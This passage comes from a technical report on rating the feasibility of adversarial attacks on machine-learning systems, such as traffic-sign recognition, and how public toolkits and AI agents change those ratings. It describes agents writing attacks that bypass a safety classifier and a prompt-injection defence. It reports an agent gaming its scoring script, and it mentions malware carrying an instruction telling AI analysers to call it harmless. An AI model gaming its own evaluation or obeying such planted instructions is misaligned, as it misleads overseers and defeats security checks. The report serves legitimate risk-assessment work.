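The success rates also cannot reach 100%, because some of the 51 defences work. One is TRADES, a form of adversarial training. To count as a success, an attack had to cut its accuracy to about 43%, half the original. The best agent in the March tests left it with 57%, but AutoAttack would also have failed, since it left a comparable TRADES model with 53%. The agents did well against k-Winners-Take-All. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut accuracy to 2%, compared with 18.5% under AutoAttack, although the two tests used separately trained copies of the model.

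In the March tests, attacking each defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees, depending on the model. At $0.51 each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts on the 51 real defences cost about $26, or $3 to $4 for each one it broke. A full evaluation took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics card, or roughly 20 to 45 minutes per defence if it covered all 75. An attempt of that length would score 0 for elapsed time under the car standard.

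### Results from 2026

AutoAdvExBench seems to have no published scores for 2026 models. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 37% result dates from mid-2025, and today's agents would very probably do better.

The closest more recent evidence is about attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents had to write a better attack algorithm, given the code and results of 33 published attacks and a script that scored new ones. The attacks search for a short piece of text that makes the target model give a chosen answer, and they require access to the model's parameters. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that filters out unsafe requests. On 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, the best published attack got past the filter 48% of the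 time. In two independent runs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote attacks that succeeded 75% and 80% of the time.

Another target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text (prompt injection). The agents' best attacks succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best published attack after automatic tuning had a success rate of 82%. The agents had developed their attacks on smaller, unrelated models and had never worked on the defended one, so the stronger attacks succeeded without being adapted to its defence.

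Developing the attacks took little computing. Each run against the safeguard model consisted of 100 experiments with a budget of 10¹⁵ calculations each, or 10¹⁷ in all. A card that performs 100 trillion calculations a second would finish them in about 17 minutes, not counting the agent's own running time. The budget for testing a finished attack was three times as large.

*Claudini* also provides the most direct evidence that a public collection of attacks helps an agent. The lowest error Opus 4.6 reached was 2.12 when it started with a single old attack and internet access, and 0.12 when it started with the full collection. For GPT-5.5, the corresponding figures were 6.03 and 1.06. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning existing attacks, with few new ideas. A toolkit may therefore save more work for an agent's user than for someone who runs its attacks one at a time, although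 the error comparison appears to rest on one run per setting.

The agents still needed some supervision. Late in one run, Opus 4.6 began to exploit the scoring script, for example by using a longer text than the rules allowed and by searching for random starting points that happened to score well. This raised its score but did not improve the attack on new requests. A proficient user would have to know to test the result on requests the agent had not used.

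Attackers without access to a model's parameters have had less success. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports tests of prompt injection against AI agents that carry out tasks for a user. Ready-made attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that the researchers adapted by hand reached only 5.6% and 3.0%, so an expert's time does not always raise the success rate by much.

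Repeated attempts can help more. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) set language models to attack other language models in 945 contests. The attacker could see the defender's answers and change its approach. It succeeded in 0% to 1% of first rounds, but in 7.9% to 16.8% of contests when it had up to 15 rounds. No person adapted the attacks, so they needed little expertise from the user, but they did need a service that would keep answering. An analyst should record that need under window of opportunity.

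### Expertise scores for defended models

The right expertise level depends on the defence and what is already public about it. The table lists suggested defaults, with the points that Common Criteria and the car standard both use.

| Target | Without an agent | With a capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Proficient (3) | Proficient (3) |
| Known defence that public attack code breaks | Proficient (3) | Proficient (3) |
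| Known defence that no public code breaks | Expert (6) | Proficient (3) if an agent breaks it in a trial |
| New defence | Expert (6) | Proficient (3) if an agent breaks it in a trial |

The table splits known defences into two rows, depending on whether public attack code exists, because running that code doesn't require an expert but implementing an attack from a paper's description still does.

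Agents could change the last two rows, but the evidence doesn't yet justify lowering their scores for every product. Even the best combination of agents in 2025 failed on 63% of the real defences, some of which no known attack would have broken. A manufacturer can settle the question for its own model more easily than an analyst can by argument, by running AutoAttack and then giving a current agent the source code. If either breaks the defence, the attack needs only a proficient person. If both fail, the expert level can stand for now. The analyst should record which agent was used and repeat the trial when a stronger one appears.

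Layman is still too low an expertise rating for most of these attacks. Someone has to set up the agent, give it a suitable target and limit, and check that the result works on new inputs. Carlini and colleagues also put their own expertise into the agent when they divided the task into steps, and a less specialised agent made no progress. That expertise is now in public code.

The three-point difference between an expert and a proficient attacker can change an attack's feasibility rating. Suppose an adaptive attack takes an expert two weeks, with public information, moderate access and standard equipment. Under the car standard it scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for access, a total of 14, which is medium feasibility. Lowering the expertise level alone would bring the total to 11, which is high. If an agent lets a proficient person do the same attack in a day, the time score also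 drops to 0 and the total is 7, which is still high.

If the manufacturer keeps the defence secret, finding out how it works adds points under knowledge of the target, not under expertise.

### Research code and deployed products

In the image tests, the attacker had the defended model and usually its source code, and could make as many attempts as the computing budget allowed. A carmaker's customers have none of this by default. The attacks also changed digital images directly, so they didn't have to survive printing, distance or a camera. A successful attack under these conditions shows that the model has a weakness, but not that someone outside the company could exploit it.

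It is also unclear whether product code would be easier or harder to attack than research code. Carlini and colleagues point out that research code is messy and poorly documented, which slows an agent down, but also short, while production software can have hundreds of thousands of lines.

Tests on commercial language models suggest that the cost of a successful attack can vary widely between products. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, estimated the cost of reliably getting four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, and that one type of attack on Grok cost $24. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal method for less than an estimated $14,000. All four models were on the market at the same time and faced the same tests,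 so an analyst who applied one model's rating to another could misjudge the attacker's costs by a factor of more than a hundred.

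## Competitions, surveys and incident records on who uses published attack code

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study that records the time and success of novices and specialists using a toolkit such as ART or Foolbox. The evidence on human users comes from experiments with other tools, public contests, surveys and records of crimes. It bears on whether a tool makes an attack easier and on whether more people attempt the attack once the tool exists. A feasibility rating depends only on whether the attack becomes easier.

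### Timed experiments with other tools

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes the closest experiment. Contractors rewrote short pieces of fiction to get descriptions of injuries past a classifier. They needed about 20 minutes per success by hand and 13 with software that helped them choose the changes. After the researchers trained the classifier on earlier attacks, the times rose to 44 and 26 minutes. The software saved 35% of the time on the original classifier and 41% on the trained one.

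This saving would not change the score under any of the rating schemes, because anything under an hour scores 0 for elapsed time. For 100 successes, one person would need about four working days by hand and three with the software, and both score 1 point under the Common Criteria. The times also exclude the preparation that a toolkit user faces, because the contractors attacked a classifier that the researchers had already set up.

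Other studies provide less evidence about effort. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes hacking challenges on a purpose-built web page. One involved a chatbot that retrained itself on users' messages, and the player had to sabotage the sales of a cookie. Each challenge had a 15-minute limit, so the study can't show how long slower participants would have needed. In *Panda or not Panda?* (2023), seven specialists tried one white-box and one query-only attack in a teaching program and gave their opinions of the program. The study included no novices for comparison.

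A very small study suggests that a toolkit's list of attacks might help users identify methods. In *Supporting AI/ML Security Workers through an Adversarial Techniques, Tools, and Common Knowledge* (2022), six AI engineers without a security background listed possible attacks on a self-driving car's object-recognition system. Those who used a structured catalogue of attacks named 39% of the correct concrete methods, while the others named 3%. The gap was much smaller for general types of attack, at 100% and 75%. A toolkit's list gives the same kind of information as the catalogue, but running a method takes much more than naming it.

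Skill still matters when all attackers have the same techniques. In tests on language models, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that expert-guided combinations of attack techniques succeeded more often than random combinations from the same pool, on every model that was susceptible at all.

### What contestants did to evade detectors

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition began in 2019 as a contest to get malware past detectors. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, entrants had white-box access and had to modify 50 malicious programs to evade up to three open-source models without breaking the programs. The winner received a graphics card and had to publish the solution.

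Packaged attack code for this task already existed. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) came with a free program that learns by trial and error which changes get a file past a detector. In one test on ransomware, it succeeded 12% of the time, and 8% after the defenders retrained their model on evasive files.

People in the contest had a far higher success rate, though the two rates aren't directly comparable because the detectors differed and the contestants had more access. A Brazilian university group that included Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin passed all 150 tests (50 files on three models). They moved the malware's contents into the part of a program file that normally holds icons and other resources, then added extra data. Their method depended on knowing how Windows program files work, which they could not have learned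 from any of the four general toolkits.

Simple tricks also worked in later years. *Against All Odds* (2020), by the winners of the 2020 defence track, cites a write-up by the entrant Wunderwuzzi23, who bypassed malware models by digitally signing the files. In the 2022 contest, described in Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022), entrants attacked a face-recognition system and a phishing detector. The team that came third in the face-recognition track pasted the target person's face onto another photograph and adjusted its position, size, rotation and transparency. An attack needed as few as eight queries to succeed and about 200 to reach its best score.

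These examples affect how much an analyst should subtract for a toolkit. The rating is based on the easiest attack, so if someone can already fool the model by pasting one photograph onto another, a free copy of projected gradient descent barely changes the rating. A toolkit changes it more when such crude methods fail.

The contests provide weaker evidence about the skill an ordinary attacker needs. Microsoft's *attack ai systems in machine learning evasion competition* (2021) invited the AI and security communities, so the entrants were not typical attackers. Kaspersky, a security company, entered two data scientists and a security expert in the 2021 malware track and two data scientists in the phishing track. Its malware team combined two fields, which could support a "multiple experts" rating, but Wunderwuzzi23's trick suggests that an attacker doesn't always need expertise in both.

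Winners' working hours don't seem to be public. The organisers rewarded successful evasion and low query counts. The contests ran for weeks, but that sets only a loose upper limit on the hours worked, because an entrant might have worked every evening or finished in a weekend.

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) explains that the organisers added a phishing track in 2021 partly to lower the barrier to entry, since web pages are easier to modify than malicious programs. They expected an easier task to attract more people. That is plausible for a contest with prizes and no legal risk, but a criminal also has to consider the profit and the chance of arrest.

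### Public attack code in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The July 2026 version has 68 case studies. One entry covers attackers who obtain existing attack implementations, and it names CleverHans, ART and Foolbox as research libraries that an attacker could use as weapons. MITRE labels this technique "Realized", which is stronger than "Feasible" or "Demonstrated".

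Of the first 51 case studies, only three are linked to the entry, and none of the three involves CleverHans, ART or Foolbox. The case studies therefore don't show that criminals have used these libraries.

| Case | Attacker | Software that MITRE counts as an attack implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Flood of ransomware variants on VirusTotal, a file-sharing service for malware analysis | Unknown | metame, which rewrites a program's code to produce variants |
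| Fraud through the Shanghai tax office's face-recognition system | Two criminals | Software that animates a still photograph, for instance by making the eyes blink |
| Fake company account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face | A researcher | EasyEdit, which changes the facts stored in a language model |

The tax fraud is the clearest example of ready-made software in a serious crime. The two men bought identity data and high-quality photographs on a black market, along with cheap customised phones. They animated the photographs, fed the videos to the tax system through a virtual camera app, and collected $77 million. They could obtain every component ready-made, so their expertise seems to rate as layman or proficient. However, their software made a convincing fake face rather than computing an adversarial example.

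Other real attackers used even simpler methods. One man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California, using forged identity documents and matching selfies in which he wore wigs, and received at least $3.4 million. Phishers blurred, cropped or stretched company logos by hand and so evaded a model that detects imitation logos, although other parts of the detection system still caught their sites. A malware prototype called Skynet included a written instruction for AI analysis tools to report that the file was harmless, but this failed on the models that Check Point's researchers tried.

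Most of the people who calculate adversarial inputs in the same catalogue are researchers. A Kaspersky team wrote a gradient-based algorithm and got most of its altered malware past one of the company's own models. MITRE's red team optimised a visual pattern on a substitute model, printed it and fooled a commercial face-identification service. These exercises are good evidence that such attacks are possible, but they don't show that criminals choose them.

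MITRE labels each case an "Incident" or an "Exercise", but not every incident is a crime. One is a researcher's discovery that anyone could register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. An analyst counting incidents to estimate how often criminals attack models would have to read each case first.

The libraries' absence from these cases is also weak evidence that criminals don't use them. An altered image doesn't show which program produced it, and a company may never learn why its model made a mistake. MITRE's *Adversarial AI Attacks* notes that attackers may use existing libraries as a starting point for their own code, which would make the libraries' role even harder to trace. The cases therefore justify doubt about claims of widespread criminal use, but not a higher score for an attack.

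### What practitioners know about attacks

Interviews with people who build models give some idea of how many could use a toolkit without further study. Participants in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) correctly answered an average of 6.64 of eight questions about machine learning, compared with 2.66 expected from guessing. Most had heard of evasion, poisoning and model stealing, but only one reported being familiar with any attack (evasion).

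In 2021, someone could be competent in machine learning without knowing how to attack a model. Such a person fits the proficient level, because they could load a model into an attack library and learn the attack's settings from the documentation. The interviews don't show how many practitioners had used a toolkit, and they cover what defenders knew five years ago, before AI assistants could explain an unfamiliar library on request.

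### How ordinary software security scores public exploit code

Analysts of ordinary software vulnerabilities have dealt with published attack code for much longer. Two of their scoring systems, both published by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, treat the code's availability as a separate input. Attack-potential schemes reflect it only through lower scores for time, expertise and equipment.

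The first is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades severity from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 has an optional metric for the maturity of exploit code, and each maturity level multiplies the score by a fixed factor. The last column shows the score each factor gives a vulnerability with a base score of 9.8 when the other optional metrics are unset.

| Exploit code maturity | Meaning | Factor | Score |
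|---|---|---|---|
| Unproven | No exploit code, or only a theoretical exploit | 0.91 | 9.0 |
| Proof of concept | Code that needs substantial changes by a skilled attacker | 0.94 | 9.3 |
| Functional | Code that works in most situations | 0.97 | 9.6 |
| High | Reliable automated code, or no code needed | 1.00 | 9.8 |

The CVSS levels correspond fairly well to the stages of an evasion attack, from an idea in a paper to research code to a library function. But going from unproven to high adds only 0.8 points here, because CVSS starts from the severe case and subtracts a little when no good exploit exists. Under the car standard, by contrast, Breier and Hou's electromagnetic attack moved from very low to high feasibility once someone published the procedure.

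Version 4.0 replaced these levels with "Unreported", "Proof-of-Concept" and "Attacked". A vulnerability counts as attacked if someone has reported an attempt to exploit it, or if a tool such as an exploit toolkit makes it easier to exploit. An analyst who sees "Attacked" therefore can't tell whether criminals are using the vulnerability or a toolkit merely includes an exploit for it. If no one sets the metric, CVSS scores it as "Attacked".

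A carmaker can miss exploit maturity altogether if it uses the CVSS-based method in Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434. That method rates attack feasibility using only the attack vector, the attack's complexity, the privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. Releasing a free toolkit for an attack doesn't directly change any of these, so the feasibility rating could stay the same.

The second system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), is about attempts. It estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a particular vulnerability within 30 days. The first version, from 2019, covered the 12 months after a vulnerability's publication and used a formula simple enough to show what public code contributed:

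log(p / (1 − p)) = −6.18 + 1.50 · C + 2.00 · W + other terms

Here p is the probability of exploitation. C is 1 if someone has published proof-of-concept code and 0 otherwise, and W is 1 if the exploit is in a ready-to-use attack tool and 0 otherwise. The other terms cover factors such as the vendor and the type of flaw. Published code multiplies the odds of exploitation by e^1.50, or about 4.5, and a ready-to-use tool multiplies them by e^2.00, or about 7.4.

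If a vulnerability without public code has a 2% chance of exploitation, the estimate rises to 8.4% with published code alone, 13.1% with a ready-to-use tool alone, and about 40% with both. Later versions use a machine-learning model with over a thousand inputs, so public code no longer has one fixed weight.

These figures show that public code and exploitation are correlated, but they don't prove that publishing the code causes the attacks. Developers tend to write exploits for popular products, which criminals would target anyway, and sometimes add an exploit to a tool because attacks have already begun. The formula's vendor terms account for some of this. The term for Microsoft products was 2.44, larger than either term for public code. What a flaw gives access to may matter at least as much as how easy it is to exploit.

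EPSS can make such estimates because security companies detect attempts to exploit known vulnerabilities and record them by vulnerability number. Evasion attacks on models have no comparable record. An analyst could borrow the idea of a separate field for public code, but would have no basis for multiplying a model's risk by 4.5 or 7.4.

### The rise in automated attacks in late 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported on both claims for ordinary hacking. Its report *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, describes attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI models carry out the steps of a network attack. Developers intended these frameworks, like the ART and Foolbox libraries, for authorised security testing.

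Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found the frameworks work faster than unaided people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency also wrote that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no new capability. In attack-potential terms, the same attacks took less time and probably less expertise.

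The NCSC observed a marked rise in attempted AI-assisted attacks since September. According to an FBI warning that Martin cites, both criminals and state-sponsored attackers use Artex, the framework getting the most attention. This is better evidence of real use than anything in ATLAS about the machine-learning libraries. The size of the rise is uncertain because the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so defenders may be counting a larger share of these attacks than of the quieter ones that people carry out by hand.

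Attacks can become easier without attempts becoming more common. Three weeks earlier, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that software makers were using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities much faster, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both reports can be right if attackers were mainly using the new tools on old weaknesses.

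The frameworks attack computer networks, so the NCSC's findings don't measure how many people run evasion attacks. The frameworks could still affect a model's rating by making it easier to gain access. The agency warns that an attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten key or unprotected programming interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Either could give the attacker the model's parameters or unlimited queries, which no machine-learning toolkit supplies. An analyst may therefore have to lower the scores for knowledge of the target and window of opportunity because of these network tools, even if the release of an attack library left those scores unchanged.

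## Scoring a traffic-sign attack before and after it is packaged

Published ratings of attacks on models give analysts little help with toolkits. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, used the attack-potential method of ISO/SAE 21434 to rate 38 attacks on vehicle cameras and the software behind them, but left out the elapsed-time factor. They said that most of the attacks exploit characteristics of the hardware, which distorts what the factor means. That makes sense for attacks on the image sensor itself, but less for stickers and printed images, because someone has to compute, print and test the pattern.

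They left out time but kept the standard's thresholds, which had the same effect as scoring time as 0. The highest possible sum fell from 57 to 38, but very low feasibility still began at 25. They therefore rated every attack as if it could be finished within a day, which is roughly as long as a toolkit user would hope to take.

They also changed the knowledge factor. A white-box attack scores 11, even if anyone can download the model's parameters, and a query-only attack scores 0. An attacker who alters the image data inside the system scores another 10 for access, because this usually requires breaking in first. An expert who alters a digital image to fool a public model therefore scores 6 + 11 + 10 + 0 = 27, which is very low feasibility. A proficient toolkit user scores 24, which is low feasibility. Most of these points are for secrecy and access barriers that don't exist when the model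 is public and accepts images from anyone.

In *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), the owner of a machine-learning system answers 33 questions, for example about how easily a particular attacker could alter the training data or submit inputs. FRAME converts the answers about feasibility to numbers from 0 to 1 and multiplies together the ones relevant to each attack. It then rescales the product and multiplies it by the success rate of similar attacks in published research and by a score for the harm.

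FRAME has no questions about public code, or about the expertise, time or equipment an attack needs. An owner might consider the attacker's skill when judging how easy something would be, but the questions don't require this. If someone added an attack to a library tomorrow, the attack's feasibility score would stay the same, though its success rate might change later if researchers used the library and published their results. Including success rates is still an advantage over attack-potential schemes, which have no factor for them.

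### Three attacks under the car standard

The table uses the example values in Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434. The levels are judgements, and the working times are assumptions.

| Attack | Attacker and working time | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered digital image, public model | Expert, up to 6 months | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
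| | Expert, up to 1 month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |
| | Proficient toolkit user, 1 day | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | High |
| Printed sign, moving car | Expert working from a paper, over 1 month | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 27 | Very low |
| | Proficient user, packaged attack works, 1 week | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | High |
| | Expert, packaged attack fails, over 1 month | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 27 | Very low |
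| Altered digital image, new defence | Expert without a library, over 1 month | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
| | Expert adapting library code, up to 1 month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |
| | Proficient user with an AI agent that succeeds, 1 day | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | High |

### An altered image and a public model

Suppose a company runs a service that reads road signs in uploaded photographs. The service uses an undefended model whose parameters anyone can download, and an attacker wants it to misread one photograph.

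Knowledge scores 0 because the parameters are public. If the company had retrained the model slightly, the attacker's copy would no longer match it exactly. Common Criteria (2022) lets the evaluator choose a value between 0 and 3 for a product that alters a public design, so the change would add at most 3 points. Access is rated easy, which scores 1, because the attacker needs the service for less than a day. Equipment scores 0 in all three cases because an ordinary computer is enough and the effort of writing the program already counts under time and expertise.

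Before packaging, an attack that takes an expert up to six months scores 24. Once it is in a toolkit, a proficient user needs only a day, and the score falls to 4. This raises feasibility from low to high and, if the impact is severe, the risk value from 3 to 5. But if the expert needs only a month, the attack scores 11 and already has high feasibility, so packaging changes neither the feasibility rating nor the risk value.

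An expert could quickly write a published method such as projected gradient descent, so a month or less is a more realistic estimate than six months. Six months better suits the first attacker, who had to invent the method. The analyst also has to look for the easiest route that existed before the toolkit. A proficient programmer who needed six months would score 21, but if an expert could do the same work in a month, the starting score should be 11.

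An analyst who also scored the handwritten program as specialised equipment would count the same work twice and make the toolkit's effect look larger. This double counting would raise the starting score from 11 to 15, which is medium, and it alone would make packaging seem to move the attack up a band.

Keeping the parameters secret might not raise the score much if the service still answers queries. In *GRAPHITE*, Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020) developed an attack that needs only the model's final answer. They tested it on a classifier of German road signs, trying to make the classifier misread each of 43 signs as each of the others, 1,806 pairs in all. When the result didn't have to withstand much change in viewing angle or light, the attack succeeded on 92.2% of pairs with an average of 566 queries. At one query a second, that takes less than ten minutes. The Adversarial Robustness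 Toolbox documentation lists both a query-only and a white-box version of GRAPHITE.

### A printed sign and a moving car

A printed sign has to fool a model from changing distances, and the attacker usually can't inspect that model. The printed signs in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) later tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general.

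The researchers used four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, and three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector. They computed each attack on two substitute detectors, stuck the printed patches on a stop sign and a 25 mph sign, and drove towards the signs. Not every car recognised both signs, so they tested 30 combinations of attack, substitute, car and sign, three times each.

Two of the 30 combinations worked all three times, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were transferred to other models. A method like FRAME, which takes its success rates from research papers, could overstate this attack's chance of success by a factor of nearly eight.

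Each combination either always worked or never did, so the 6.67% isn't the chance that any one car will miss a sign. Repeating a failed attempt would probably achieve little, but changing the sticker might help. Two of the six designs worked against the vulnerable car's stop-sign recognition, so someone with access to that car and all six designs could print them and find a working one in an afternoon.

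Part of the difference between the papers and the cars may come from how the cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, and waited up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered it. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. If the attack succeeds with probability p at each of m moments, and the moments are independent, the chances are:

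hiding a sign = pᵐ

making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding a sign works about 3% of the time and making one appear works about 97%. Wang and colleagues used a fuller version of this model to estimate how often one published method would succeed against six research models it hadn't been built for, and got 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing. An analyst should therefore rate hiding a stop sign and adding a false speed limit as separate attacks.

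Under this model, the road tests could also understate how well hiding works at normal speed. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres from the sign. The approach takes about 22 seconds at that speed but less than four at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign and the attack works 90% of the time in each second, the chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach is about 9% at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. Blur and vibration at higher speed could raise or lower p, so these figures don't replace a road test.

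Knowledge scores 0 because Wang and colleagues used public detectors and datasets and didn't need the carmakers' designs. Access scores 4, assuming the attacker has to borrow or rent the right car for several days of testing, although putting a sticker on a public sign takes only minutes. Equipment scores 0 because the attack needs only a printer and an ordinary computer.

None of the three attacks was available as code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them from the papers and consulted each paper's authors. This supports the expert level for the unpackaged attack. If the work takes more than a month, the total is 27, or very low feasibility. If someone then packaged the attacks, a proficient user might find a sticker that works against the vulnerable car within a week, for a total of 8, or high feasibility. The same package would fail against the other three cars, and an expert would have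 to redesign the attack. If that took more than a month, the total would still be 27.

Two products can therefore get ratings at opposite ends of the scale even though attackers have the same toolkit. The test results don't prove that the other cars are safe, because Wang and colleagues tried only three attacks and two substitutes. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but they got this figure by adding up all sales of five brands. They tested only four cars, and one model may not represent everything its maker sells.

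The access score is also disputable. Breier and Hou would base it on the attacker with the widest access who can still cause the harm. Someone who owns the same car model can test stickers as long as necessary, so access would score 0. The unpackaged attack would then total 23, which changes its rating from very low to low. The packaged attack would total 4, and its rating would remain high.

GRAPHITE shows that a library can already take over some of the physical work. It chooses the size, shape and position of the stickers, whereas users of an earlier sticker attack had to experiment by hand to decide where to put them. In one field test, the stickers fooled the classifier in 201 of 210 photographs. But the query-only version needed about 126,000 queries per pair of signs to make a pattern that withstands changes in angle and light. If each query meant driving past a sign for 22 seconds,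 that would take 32 days without a break. The attacker would therefore have to use a substitute model or find a way to feed images directly into a camera unit.

### A model with a new defence

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) introduces a typical new defence. To test it physically, the researchers put two printed bars on a real Speed Limit 35 sign, covering about 19% of its surface. They photographed the sign from four distances, up to about 4.6 metres, and classified each photograph with four models. The ordinary models classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the defended ones in 12.

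Sixteen cases are too few for a reliable percentage. A driver at 30 mph covers 4.6 metres in about a third of a second. The larger problem for a rating is that the researchers computed the bars on other models rather than the defended network. They did not test adaptive attacks by someone with the network's parameters, leaving those to future work. The test therefore shows that existing stickers work less well, but not how long an expert would need to design better ones.

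The third set of ratings in the table assumes a digital attack on a defended model with public parameters, so only the defence differs from the first example. If the library's attacks fail, an expert has to adapt them. The library's basic attack code could still cut the work from six weeks to three. The score would then fall from 24 to 11 with no change in expertise.

The defence raises the attacker's score from 4 to 11, because an attack that took a proficient user a day now takes an expert weeks. Both scores fall in the high-feasibility band, so the defended model gets the same rating as an undefended one. A band this wide can hide the benefit of a defence as well as the effect of a toolkit.

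An AI agent could remove even those 7 points, although the best combination that Carlini and colleagues tested in mid-2025 broke only 37% of real defences. If analysts applied Breier and Hou's default for untested hardware to models, a new defence would leave the score at 4 until an adaptive attack against it had failed.

### The highest possible score after packaging

Suppose a toolkit makes an attack so easy that time, expertise and equipment all score 0. Only knowledge, at most 11 points, and access, at most 10, can then add to the total. The highest possible total is 21, which is rated low feasibility. Secrecy and restricted access alone therefore can't bring the rating down to very low, which starts at 25.

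A proficient user who finishes within a day adds 3 points, which brings the total to at most 24, still a rating of low. A rating of very low then requires at least one more point from time or equipment, for example because the user needs two days instead of one.

| Knowledge and access | Layman, within a day | Proficient, within a day |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly confidential, difficult access | 21 (low) | 24 (low) |
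| Confidential, difficult access | 17 (medium) | 20 (low) |
| Strictly confidential, unlimited access | 11 (high) | 14 (medium) |
| Public, difficult access | 10 (high) | 13 (high) |

The last row matters most for a manufacturer. If the attacker needs no secret information, a one-day attack scores 13 points or fewer even when access is difficult, which is high feasibility. Breier and Hou treat knowledge as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs controlled information and can't recover it from a unit of the same type. To count its model as secret, a carmaker that installs the same one in every car would have to show that nobody can extract it from a second-hand part.

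Common Criteria has one exception that isn't among the car standard's example values, an access level called "none" for cases in which the attacker can't get the access an attack needs. This level has no points because the attack can't succeed. A toolkit can make this rating no longer apply. For example, if a company replaces its model every week and each replacement makes old attacks useless, an attack that takes two weeks to prepare can't work. If a toolkit reduces preparation to a day, the attacker has six days left to use the attack.

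### Whether existing schemes capture toolkits

The basic method reflects packaging, since the points change in all three examples. The feasibility rating reflects it less reliably, because the high band is so wide that the digital image stays in it even when its points fall from 11 to 4.

Defenders of the car standard can reply that a rating exists to help a company decide what to fix. An attack that scores 11 already has the highest feasibility rating, so the company should have dealt with it before the toolkit appeared. That is reasonable for a single attack, but less satisfactory when a company has 50 attacks rated high and must decide where to start.

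Common Criteria does distinguish between 11 and 4. At the second of its five levels of vulnerability analysis, a product passes if the easiest successful attack scores 11 but fails if it scores 4. Abouelnaga and Jakobs keep the same division in a five-step rating for cars, in which 10 to 13 points give a rating of 4 and 9 or fewer give a rating of 5.

The car standard can also exaggerate a toolkit's effect, because its time score jumps after one month. The next table shows the score for an expert attacking the public model when only the time changes.

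| Expert's working time | ISO/SAE 21434, Annex G | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 day | 7 (high feasibility) | 7 (Basic) |
| Up to 1 week | 8 (high) | 8 (Basic) |
| Up to 1 month | 11 (high) | 11 (Enhanced-Basic) |
| Up to 2 months | 24 (low) | 14 (Moderate) |
| Up to 4 months | 24 (low) | 20 (High) |
| Up to 6 months | 24 (low) | 24 (High) |
| Over 6 months | 26 (very low) | 26 (Beyond High) |

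Under the car standard, this attack cannot have medium feasibility, however long the expert takes. Nobody can estimate attack time precisely enough to justify a rating that skips medium. The rating also depends on the table used. With the time scale that Abouelnaga and Jakobs list, the score for an attack taking up to six months falls from 24 to 17, which is medium.

The points can be changed, which is a partial remedy. Evaluators may adjust the Common Criteria values, and a carmaker could replace the example values in Annex G with the finer time scale. Five weeks would then score 7, and the whole attack would score 14.

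Adjusting the points makes ratings from different companies harder to compare. An analyst who changes the points also has to reconsider the thresholds. Kühr and colleagues removed a factor worth up to 19 points without reconsidering the thresholds, which made very low ratings rarer.

Another problem is that adding the factors treats them as separate, when downloading a single toolkit can lower time, expertise and equipment together. One change can also affect several factors without a toolkit. In the steering attack by ud din and Ahmed, doing without the car's design data lowered the score by 13 points, 7 from knowledge and the other 6 from time and expertise.

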